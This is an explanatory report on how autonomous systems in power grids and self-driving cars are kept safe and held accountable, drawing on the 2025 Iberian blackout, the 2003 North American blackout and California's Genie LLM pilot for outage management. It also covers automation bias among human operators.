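# Safety and accountability of autonomous AI in power grids and self-driving vehicles

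## Autonomy, context and safety assurance in grids and vehicles

Software now makes or shapes decisions in power grids and cars, where a mistake can kill. Companies such as Waymo carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, while in grid control rooms artificial intelligence (AI) mostly advises and a trained person decides. Both uses raise much the same safety questions. Autonomy is how much a system may do before a person has to agree or step in, and contextual awareness is how well it recognizes the circumstances that bear on a decision. Safety assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Accountability is the duty to explain a system's wrong decision and bear consequences for it, whether before a regulator, a court or the public. Liability is the part of accountability that the law enforces through damages or penalties.

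### How a grid stays up

FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), an introduction by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, gives two reasons why running an electricity grid is hard. Storing electricity in bulk is still expensive, so power plants must produce it at the instant somebody uses it. Alternating current also spreads over every available path between generators and customers, so nobody can direct it with a valve as they would a gas. An organisation called the system operator keeps the grid balanced and within its limits, minute by minute. The system operator is RTE in France, ERCOT in most of Texas, and TenneT in the Netherlands and much of Germany.

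Frequency shows whether generation matches demand. The standard is 60 cycles a second in the United States and 50 in Europe. The frequency rises when plants generate more than customers use and falls when they generate less. The sudden loss of one large generator in Kentucky can lower the frequency across the grid from Miami to Toronto. The inertia of heavy spinning turbines briefly slows the drop, and within a fraction of a second the governor on each turbine lets in more steam. Automatic generation control, a central program, then adjusts the output of plants across a wider area. If the frequency still drops too far, relays cut off blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest, which is called load shedding.

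Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place, so it needs separate care. Operators keep it within limits using reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains electric and magnetic fields in equipment but does no useful work. Too little reactive power makes voltage sag and can cause it to collapse, while too much, which tends to occur when customers draw little power, can raise voltage until insulation fails and dangerous arcs form. High voltage is currently the more common problem in France. RTE's *Safety Report 2024* (2025) records no difficulty with low voltage that year but a persistently high number of breaches of the upper limits.

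When a fault occurs, such as a tree touching a line, a protective relay detects the surge of current and opens a circuit breaker within milliseconds. Often the relay reconnects the line after a preset delay, in case the fault has cleared. If it has not, the relay disconnects the line again and leaves it disconnected. Backup relays act if the first ones fail, but they switch off a larger part of the network.

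No person can react at that speed, so much of control-room work is preparation. Its central principle is the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single line, generator or other element. FERC staff explain that after such a loss, operators must bring the system back within normal limits within 30 minutes, and into a state where it could survive the next loss. Without that margin, one failure overloads neighbouring lines, their relays disconnect them, and the load shifts onto still others in a cascade. The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio and spread through eastern Canada into New York and New England.

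The N-1 rule covers failures one at a time, so it does not address common-cause failures, in which several parts fail together for the same reason. A single lightning strike can take out two lines on the same towers, so operators in some areas plan for the loss of two or three elements at once. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries create a newer risk of this kind. They feed the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, and FERC staff warn that a single fault can knock out many of them together because of how their controls work. Software can also be a shared cause, since a bug in a program is present in every car in a fleet that runs it.

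*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how grid engineers still work largely by hand when a line is heading for overload. They can switch lines to reroute power, change the output of power plants, limit consumption or draw on batteries, and they try each idea in a simulator first. Every remedy has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and a power plant needs 12 minutes to change its output, the engineer has 8 minutes to decide whether to use the plant.

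### How a car drives itself

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within its operating domain. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light, scan the surroundings. Software classifies what they detect as cars, cyclists, traffic cones or other objects, and predicts where each will be over the next few seconds. A planning program picks a path and a speed, and controllers turn the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats many times a second. An early error carries through to the later steps. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a fixed object, it will predict that the pedestrian stays put, and the planner will choose a path based on that prediction.

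The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association that defines six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 2 and 4 matter most for the cases that follow. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human remains the driver, watching the road and correcting the system. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its operating domain and must cope by itself when something goes wrong. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it sounds an alert.

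The operating domain, or "operational design domain", is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. It can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. A system's "Level 4" classification applies only within its domain.

A system's fallback is what happens when it cannot continue normally. At Level 2, the driver takes over. A Level 4 vehicle has to bring itself to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. It may also receive remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere helps but the car still does the driving. In another of SAE's examples, a driverless car stops before an object that seems too big to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag,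 and instructs the car to proceed. Remote driving, in which the distant person steers and brakes, does not count as driving automation.

The SAE levels describe what the driver and the system are each supposed to do, and a higher level is not evidence of a safer car. SAE International states that the document defining them imposes no requirements on the systems it classifies. A level applies to whichever feature is running, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. The level depends on the feature's design and does not change with the driver's behavior, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

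### A ladder of autonomy

SAE's levels are defined around a driver, so they do not carry over to a control room. Grading each function separately is a more general approach. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Five levels of automation are enough to cover both cars and grids.

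| Rung | On the road | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| The system informs | Forward-collision warning | Overload alarm in the control room |
| The system recommends | Navigation device that suggests a faster route | GridOptions, a tool that suggests remedies for overloaded lines |
| The system acts after approval | Driverless car that waits for a remote assistant before it drives over an object | Dispatch software that sends new output targets to power plants once a dispatcher approves them |
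| The system acts unless stopped | Level 2 steering and speed control | Automatic generation control |
| The system acts alone | Level 4 robotaxi | Protective relays and automatic load shedding |

Machine learning has entered grid control mainly at low levels of autonomy. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes GridOptions, which TenneT uses, as one of the first AI-based tools of its kind in a working control room. The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and presents evidence for and against several options to encourage operators to think before accepting one. Operators cannot yet steer the search or send an idea back for refinement. ERCOT's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) likewise presents machine learning as a source of forecasts, real-time insights and recommendations for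 operators.

The safety gained by switching a system from acting alone to "acts after approval" depends on how much the approver can see. A remote assistant who misreads a camera image will approve the wrong action, and the car will carry it out as approved.

"Acts unless stopped" is even less reliable, because it depends on somebody who is paying attention and has time to object. The last time to decide matters here too, since a veto that arrives after it changes nothing. Koster and colleagues, who observed TenneT's operators at work and asked them to think aloud, found that forecasts become more certain as an event approaches, while the time left to act on them shrinks.

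Some functions sit between rungs. RTE has built a controller called NAZA for areas of about ten substations, to help the lower-voltage parts of its network absorb wind and solar power. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, places it in a layer that works in seconds, between protection devices that work in milliseconds and a control centre that works in minutes to days. NAZA uses model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates how the network will respond over a short period and chooses actions accordingly. The control centre sets the targets, but NAZA chooses and makes the individual corrections. RTE expects to need more automation of this kind, and its *R&D Strategic Roadmap 2025-2028* (2025) describes a move towards automation spread across the network, "particularly over very short timeframes".

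The systems on the top rung of the ladder differ greatly between the two sectors. On the grid, the devices that act alone are mostly simple ones that measure something, compare it with a threshold and trip. LF Energy, an open-source software foundation, reports that one piece of RTE's software for circuit-breaker failures runs on a 10-millisecond cycle. RTE also keeps two automatic schemes against voltage collapse, and neither had to act in 2024. An engineer can write down the conditions that will set off a relay, but nobody can do the same for the actions of a robotaxi, which relies on large learned models in streets full of people. A system's rung therefore shows how much it is permitted to do alone, but is a poor guide to how hard its behaviour is to predict.

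### What it takes to grasp a situation

Contextual awareness breaks down into three abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

An autonomous system has to perceive the relevant facts. A car with a failed radar sensor may not reliably detect objects in its path. In a power grid, the relevant facts include whether each circuit breaker is open or closed, which determines where current can flow. If the control room's computer shows an open breaker as closed, every calculation that follows will be based on the wrong grid layout.

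It also has to interpret those facts correctly. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. It then drove past the bus after a remote assistant answered "No" to a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The cameras had captured the bus well enough, but the assistant misinterpreted the scene. Grid data can be misinterpreted too. A line at 80 per cent of its limit looks healthy, but if losing the line next to it would push it to 120 per cent, the grid already breaks the N-1 rule, even though every reading on the screen is normal.

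The hardest ability is recognising when a situation lies outside the operating domain. SAE gives the example of a highway driving system that needs visible lane lines. It can handle a short faded stretch by using a digital map or following the car in front, but when the lines are missing for longer it has to ask the human to take over. A grid model trained on ordinary days faces a similar problem when several power lines are out for repair and a sensor has stopped reporting. Xie's research review, *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, warns that learned models may behave unpredictably in conditions not covered by their training. It calls for monitors that run alongside the AI and hand control to a verified rule-based controller or to people when the AI's decisions leave safe bounds.

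In road vehicles, SAE's definitions make the automated driving system responsible for determining whether a change in conditions calls for fallback. The same software that may be unable to handle the new conditions therefore has to detect that it can't. A separate monitor helps, provided it does not depend on the same sensors or training data. If it does, the monitor and the driving system can fail from a common cause.

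### Evidence of safety

Engineers and regulators use several methods to judge whether a system is safe enough. Simulation tests a system in many artificial situations, including ones too dangerous to stage for real. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. A pre-action check tries a proposed action on a model of the physical system before anyone carries it out, as grid engineers already do by hand. Human supervision lets a person correct or overrule the system. Field statistics compare a system's record over many miles or hours of real operation with a benchmark such as human drivers. Incident investigation traces a single failure to its causes, and the NTSB does this to recommend changes that would prevent a repeat.

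Xie finds that research on AI for power systems still relies heavily on accuracy scores from stored data and on a limited range of simulated scenarios. A demand forecast can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in the one hour when spare capacity is low. Xie argues that before control room operators depend on such tools, they need stress tests built around specific grid emergencies, trials in which the AI's outputs feed back into the system it controls, a working fallback, and records that show afterwards who or what made each decision.

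Statistics from the field are closer to reality but can also mislead, because a stable total can hide a rise in more serious events. RTE grades significant events on its network from 0, the mildest, through A to F. In 2024 it counted 170 events at grade A or above, about as many as in 2023, but 38 of them were grade B, up from fewer than a dozen a year between 2017 and 2023. Most of the 38 concerned power flows, and they included complex operating conditions in which risk temporarily exceeded the level RTE accepts.

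Safety evidence carries more weight when someone can demand it. RTE's concession to run the French transmission network requires it to produce a safety report every year. In the United States, the Energy Policy Act of 2005 introduced mandatory reliability standards for everyone who owns, runs or uses the high-voltage grid. As FERC staff put it, Congress did not "outlaw" blackouts. A regulator can enforce the standards but cannot guarantee that the grid stays up, because blackouts can happen even when a company follows every rule.

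### Stopping a car and keeping a grid running

A self-driving car can usually stop when something goes wrong, so its designers can make slowing down, pulling over or asking for help the default response to almost any kind of doubt. How safe the stop is depends on what has failed. SAE's minimal risk condition covers both a car that leaves traffic to park on the shoulder and one that stops in its current path. Stopping in a live lane may lead to a rear-end collision, and a stationary car can block a fire engine or a railway line. SAE therefore describes the stop as reducing the risk of a crash, not eliminating it. Even so, stopping gives a person time to arrive and deal with the problem.

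A grid has no equivalent, because if a control program freezes, current keeps flowing, customers keep switching things on and off, and an overloaded line keeps heating up. The fallback therefore has to be something that takes over control, either a simpler controller or the staff on shift. Operators and relays can protect the rest of the network by disconnecting some customers or letting a region separate into an electrical island that balances its own supply and demand, but each of these measures causes some of the harm that the operator exists to prevent.

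Shutting down an entire power grid is itself an accident. Most power plants need outside electricity to start, so after a total blackout operators have to begin with the few "black start" generators that can start without it, then use them to restore the rest of the grid.

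## The Iberian blackout of 2025

The blackout that struck Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows what automatic devices can do to a grid when each one responds only to conditions at its own connection, although artificial intelligence did not cause it. The grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. The main account is the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from a panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators. The panel calls the blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

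### Reactive power and voltage

In a simple heater on an alternating-current grid, voltage and current rise and fall together, and all the energy turns into heat. A motor behaves differently because its coils store energy in a magnetic field during one part of each cycle and return it in the next. A capacitor, two conductors with an insulator between them, does the same with an electric field but with the opposite timing. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth flow of energy.

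By convention, capacitors "produce" reactive power and coils "absorb" it. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, a lecture by a power engineer at Imperial College London, gives the rule that matters for operators: producing reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both at once. Its net production is roughly

Q = aV² − bI²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and a and b depend on the line. Voltage changes little from hour to hour, so the first term is almost constant. The second grows with the square of the current, so a line that carries half the current absorbs only a quarter as much reactive power. Heavily loaded lines therefore pull voltage down, and lightly loaded lines push it up.

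Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so when voltage rises in a region, equipment nearby has to absorb the excess. Conventional power plants do this smoothly and automatically by adjusting the current in their rotors. Operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb a fixed block of reactive power, but in Spain staff switched these by hand. The inverters of solar and wind farms can control voltage too, and Portugal requires them to do so. But Spanish rules at the time held renewable plants to a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while generating 100 would absorb only 10 when its output fell to 50.

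Wind and solar supplied about 70 per cent of Spain's generation that day, much of it from the south-west. Ten conventional plants, fewer than usual, were providing automatic voltage control, and most were in the centre and north.

### From oscillation to collapse

The trouble began with oscillations, in which power swings back and forth between parts of a grid. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, with a swing about every 1.6 seconds. Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a slower, well-known swing between the Iberian Peninsula and eastern Europe.

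Red Eléctrica, Spain's system operator, responded to the oscillations with standard measures. It reconnected ten high-voltage lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some shunt reactors because voltage had dipped during the oscillations. The oscillations stopped, but less power was now flowing over more lines, so each line carried less current and absorbed less reactive power. Voltage rose, although at 12:32 it was still within Spain's limits.

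Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes the next 84 seconds from the panel's 472-page report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points. Over the next minute, large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and smaller wind and solar units lose another 208 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it. |
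| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. The link to Morocco has already gone. |
| 12:33:24 | The last connection, a direct-current link to France, disconnects. |

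Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left nearby lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage at plants still running, and their relays then disconnected them too. Rooftop solar panels added to the problem. When their inverters shut off, the homes began drawing power from the grid, and neither the system operator nor the local network companies could monitor or control most of these systems.

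A relay that disconnects a solar farm at high voltage protects the farm's equipment, but it cannot detect whether a hundred other relays are about to do the same. Some of these relays were also set wrongly. The panel found thresholds below the voltage that plants had to tolerate, and some relays acted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Even with correct settings, Spain's rules left little room for error, because the 400-kilovolt grid was allowed to run at up to 435 kilovolts for short periods and some plants had to stay connected only up to the same voltage.

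Automatic load shedding then made matters worse. It responds to falling frequency, and the loss of so many plants was making frequency fall, so the relays disconnected blocks of customers as designed. Those customers' motors had been absorbing reactive power, and the current the customers drew had been loading the lines. Bialek's *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* explains that losing both tended to push voltage higher. More generators disconnected, so the frequency fell further. Load shedding can also cut off solar generation that shares a circuit with the customers, and the panel recommends schemes that avoid this.

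### Why nobody stopped it

Spain had unused equipment that could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of its shunt-reactor capacity was connected, partly because operators had switched reactors off during the oscillations. An operator had to decide to reconnect each one, and there was no time. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Its recommendations include more automation, specifically of the reactors, so that they can control the voltage without waiting for an operator.

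More inertia would not have prevented the blackout, although many commentators blamed solar power for the lack of it. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe when the grid had more spinning mass, because the loss of generators weakened the forces that keep distant machines in step. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, also rejects both low inertia and an excess of renewable energy as the cause.

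The panel found no single cause. Conventional plants had also underperformed. Several large ones met their reactive power requirements less than 75 per cent of the time and faced no financial penalty when they didn't. In Bialek's view, Spain ran a grid full of renewable generation with controls that had evolved for a conventional one. That explanation fits the evidence better than blaming either solar panels or one faulty relay. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said after the panel's first report that nothing in it pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

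In the North American blackout of August 2003, operators had far more time to act but did not know that they needed to. According to the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed shortly after 2:14 p.m. without any warning that it had stopped. Operators who know that a screen is dead can telephone other control rooms for readings, but FirstEnergy's staff took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring company phoned at 2:32 about a line that had tripped and reconnected, FirstEnergy's operators had no record of it. Three major lines then sagged into trees and disconnected between 3:05 and 3:41. The wider cascade began shortly after 4:05, nearly two hours after the alarms failed, and about 50 million people lost power.

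### Restoration and cost

Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. on 29 April, roughly 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's transmission grid at about 4 a.m., roughly 16 hours after it. Crews restored power from the live connections with France and Morocco and from black-start power stations. Several black-start attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia. Red Eléctrica (2026) counts more than 7,000 remote switching operations during the restoration.

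The CNMC, Spain's markets and competition regulator, later judged the recovery "swift and effective". It also found that nobody had tested the whole process beforehand, and that some power stations in the restoration plan were unavailable when operators needed them (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The recovery worked because operators could turn to other plants. The European panel wants realistic tests of the stations in the plan every three years.

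Traffic lights, metro systems and hospitals lost power, and mobile phones worked badly or not at all, according to Ara's *The unfinished puzzle of the great blackout* (2026). Trains stopped with passengers aboard. Spanish news media linked several deaths to the power cut, including those of three family members in Galicia who inhaled generator fumes. CEOE, the Spanish employers' confederation, put the early economic cost at about €1.6 billion, while analysts at the bank RBC estimated between €2.25 billion and €4.5 billion. The oil company Repsol put its losses from halted refineries above €100 million, according to Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations*.

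Restarting the grid cost comparatively little. The regulator set the amount at €38.7 million and charged it to electricity bills, according to Público's *La CNMC fija el coste de reposición posapagón en 38,7 millones* (2026). Consumer associations objected, and the regulator replied that it had no power to charge the state budget instead.

### Why rare blackouts matter so much

Blackouts on this scale are rare, but they account for a large part of the harm that blackouts do. Researchers describe the pattern with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance that a blackout exceeds size s falls only slowly as s grows. Above some threshold s₀,

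P(S > s) = (s/s₀)^−α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.3, one blackout in 20 is more than ten times the threshold size. If blackout sizes followed a bell curve, blackouts that far above the typical size would practically never happen.

The value 1.3 comes from US data. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) estimated an exponent of 2.3 ± 0.3 for the probability density of US blackout sizes from 1984 to 2002. That exponent equals α + 1, so α lies between about 1.0 and 1.6. The estimate is based on some 60 blackouts that each affected more than about 230,000 customers, and the data could not rule out other heavy-tailed distributions. *Large blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) used records up to 2006 and also found strong support for a power law, with no decline in the frequency of large blackouts over the period.

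If harm is proportional to the number of customers affected and α is above 1, blackouts larger than s account for a share (s/s₀)^(1−α) of the total harm. At α = 1.3, the 5 per cent of blackouts that exceed ten times the threshold cause half of the harm. At α = 1.6, blackouts of that size cause a quarter. As α approaches 1, the average blackout size grows without bound, limited only by the size of the grid. If no blackout could exceed 100 times the threshold, the share at α = 1.3 would drop from a half to about a third.

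A trial on ordinary days therefore gives little information about the most important risk. If a new control program doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophic blackout from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, a trial year would still have a 90 per cent chance of passing without one, compared with 95 per cent under the old program. These chances are so close that a year without a blackout cannot show which program is safer. Simulated emergencies help, and so do records of smaller failures, which happen often enough to count.

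Spain had records of disconnections before the blackout. In June 2026 a representative of the electricity companies' association told the lower house of parliament that disconnections of generators and customers had increased 4.5-fold between 2021 and 2023. High voltage had also disconnected equipment on 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout. The association has an interest in blaming the system operator, but it pointed out that the European panel had also singled out the 22 April event. The panel now recommends that network companies investigate every unexpected disconnection, including those on otherwise normal days.

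### The dispute over blame

The panel's job was to explain the blackout, and it expressly declined to assign liability. Doing so would have been awkward anyway because ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists one expert from Red Eléctrica and three from the CNMC among its members, though experts from Austria and Hungary led the work. Both sides of the Spanish dispute have since argued from the same engineering facts.

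Red Eléctrica (2026), the grid operator, maintains that the panel's report shows no cause attributable to it. In its own 2025 investigation, it had argued that several factors combined in a way that went beyond the N-1 rule. The heads of the power companies Endesa and Iberdrola told a Senate committee in February 2026 that Red Eléctrica was solely responsible, according to Ara's *Endesa and Iberdrola again point the finger at Red Eléctrica* (2026).

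The panel's findings differ from both accounts. Generating companies were responsible for plants that did not control voltage well enough and for relays that disconnected those plants too early. Red Eléctrica ran a grid whose reactors had to be switched manually. The rules also caused some of the trouble, since Spain required solar farms like those operating at a fixed power factor to do so. Breaking a rule did not by itself make a company the cause of the blackout.

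Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that the regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica on 17 April 2026, along with 19 other cases over power plants. It later opened many more, some about conduct on other days. The CNMC (2026) stated that alleging these breaches does not in itself blame the companies for the blackout, because the blackout had many causes. The cases can take nine to 18 months, depending on their gravity.

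Red Eléctrica is accused of a "very serious" infringement. Renovables Verdes' *The CNMC increases the number of sanctioning proceedings for the electricity blackout* puts the maximum fine for such infringements at €60 million or 10 per cent of annual turnover, and reports that the government may take the final decision. In May 2026 Red Eléctrica (2026) asked the regulator to dismiss the case, arguing that the accusations were too vague to answer and alleging a conflict of interest within the CNMC.

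The regulator separately cut the operator's performance incentive for 2025 by 84 per cent because of forecasting errors and a steep rise in the use of gas to stabilise the grid, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026).

By 3 December 2026 the CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines. These are for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Only three cases, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, involve "very serious" allegations, as El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports. The regulator expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*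 (2026).

Compensation is separate from fines. Repsol has said it intends to claim for its losses. The energy company Naturgy, which faces 11 of the regulator's cases, has passed the claims it received to its insurers and set aside no money of its own, according to Economía Digital's *Naturgy se escuda en sus aseguradoras y no hace provisiones* (2026).

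## California's grid operator and AI assistants in the control room

None of the devices that brought down the Iberian grid used AI. The control rooms that use AI mostly use it for paperwork. One of the better-documented cases is the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid. In 2025 CAISO began a pilot of Genie, an assistant from the energy software vendor Open Access Technology International (OATI). Genie uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT.

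### What Genie reads and produces

In a control room, an "outage" is a piece of equipment out of service, often because a crew is repairing it. Most of these outages don't cut power to any customers. OATI, the vendor, blurs this distinction on its website by presenting California as the first US state "to manage power outages using artificial intelligence". *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, CAISO's technology chief and a senior adviser, more modestly presents Genie as help with processing maintenance requests.

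According to CAISO's *Outages*, companies must report every transmission outage to the operator with its cause and remedy, and the operator coordinates and approves the schedule. Requests peak in spring and autumn. Staff check each request against other records and run simulations, because the requests are later used in market operations and reliability studies. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare the work to airport security, where staff must verify every entry because one error can have serious consequences. The vendor argues that automation is worthwhile because even a minute per report adds up over 200 or 300 outages.

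Genie learns from past requests and operating procedures. It also matches outages with maps, live grid measurements and weather, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025). It warns about requests that look abnormal, notes which parts of the grid a request affects, and recommends next steps. Operators can also type questions. In one of CAISO's examples, an operator asks for maintenance requests that could limit Path 66, the main alternating-current link between California and Oregon, on the following day.

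Genie answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the stored documents and passes the relevant ones to the language model, which writes an answer with references to them. Several software agents divide the work. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*, one agent extracts keywords such as the names of lines and transformers, which engineers have found by reading. A developer told the outlet that there could eventually be hundreds of agents.

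These agents handle information and do not operate equipment. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan state that Genie's suggestions are advisory and that operators make the final decision. Genie is therefore on the two lowest rungs of the autonomy ladder, since it informs operators by summarising outages and recommends next steps.

CAISO has said much more about its hopes for Genie than about measured results. According to Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*, CAISO planned in July 2025 to add Genie to the outage system by December if it cut review times without harming reliability. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan give no error rate or figure for time saved. A disclaimer in OATI's slide deck about the pilot, *Inside CAISO's Journey to Efficiency and Reliability with AI* (2025), states that CAISO is evaluating the product and cannot endorse it.

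The most important error rate is the share of relevant outages that Genie omits. If it handled 300 outages a day and missed 1 per cent, it would omit three every day. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent test cases without a miss.

OATI tests each agent separately before combining them, which makes faults easier to find. But errors pass from one agent to the next. If five agents work in sequence and each is independently right 99 per cent of the time, all five will be right only about 95 per cent of the time. The later tests of the combined system therefore matter more than the agents' individual scores.

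### How a missing outage could overload a line

A person who relies on Genie's summary can open a circuit breaker, though Genie itself cannot. Suppose four identical lines, each able to carry 400 megawatts (MW), feed a city that will need 750 MW tomorrow. Line A is already out for repair, and a crew asks to take line B out of service. An engineer asks Genie which outages affect the city, and the answer omits line A.

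The engineer then studies a grid in which lines A, C and D are in service. Each carries 250 MW, and if one fails, the other two carry 375 MW each. The plan passes the N-1 rule, so the engineer approves it. In reality, only C and D remain in service once the crew switches off B. They carry 375 MW each, so no overload alarm sounds. If C then fails, D has to carry 750 MW, nearly twice its limit. D's relay disconnects it, and the city loses power.

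As a second safeguard, control rooms run a program called real-time contingency analysis, which repeats the N-1 test every few minutes using measurements from the grid. It would probably detect that line A is open and warn the operators, who could reconnect B or reduce the flow. Engineers can also take their list of outages straight from the database. The danger grows when people check the summary instead of the database.

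The second defence can fail for the same reason as the first. During the North American blackout of August 2003, the Midwest ISO, which oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid, lost its contingency analysis for most of the afternoon. The U.S.-Canada task force traced the failure to a line outage in Indiana that was missing from the model, so the calculated flows did not match the measured ones. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on. The next attempt failed because a second outage was missing from the model. Staff had the tool fully working again at 4:04 p.m., about two minutes before the wider cascade.

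Retrieval-augmented generation offers limited protection against omissions. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan present it as a way to reduce "hallucinations", in which a language model invents facts. References let an operator check each item in an answer, but they do not reveal missing items. For example, the search might miss a request that names a substation without mentioning Path 66, and the operator could not tell from the list alone that it was incomplete.

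In a 2024 report, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US national laboratory, proposed an assistant with a stronger check. Called eGridGPT, it is a research design for helping operators interpret alarms and procedures and choose a response. It pairs a language model with a digital twin, a simulation of the grid that takes in live measurements. The twin can test a proposed response before a certified operator decides whether to act. CAISO's description of Genie includes no such pre-action check. The check depends on the twin having the right list of equipment. If line A's outage is missing from the twin too, the bad plan will pass.

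The laboratory has since become the National Laboratory of the Rockies, or NLR. NLR's presentation *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists principles for organisations that need to be highly reliable, including a reluctance to oversimplify complex situations. A tool that condenses hundreds of outage reports makes that principle harder to follow.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

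CAISO relies on its operators to catch Genie's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice over other evidence, makes this harder. People may miss a problem because the computer did not flag it, or follow bad advice even when they have better information.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested both errors with students in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that pointed out events and recommended responses, and others had only the instruments. When the computer failed to point out an event, students who used it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. The omitted outage on line A is an error of this type. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

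Expertise gives professionals only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

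Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation removed. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even when they rarely practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Those mental skills are closer to a control-room operator's job than handling the controls is.

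Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline among experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop.

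None of these experiments took place in a grid control room. Stewart and colleagues warn that operators may lose the skill and contextual awareness to notice when AI makes a risky decision, but they offer no measurements. The concern is still plausible for outage reports, because reading them, though repetitive, is one way an engineer learns what is out of service and what depends on it.

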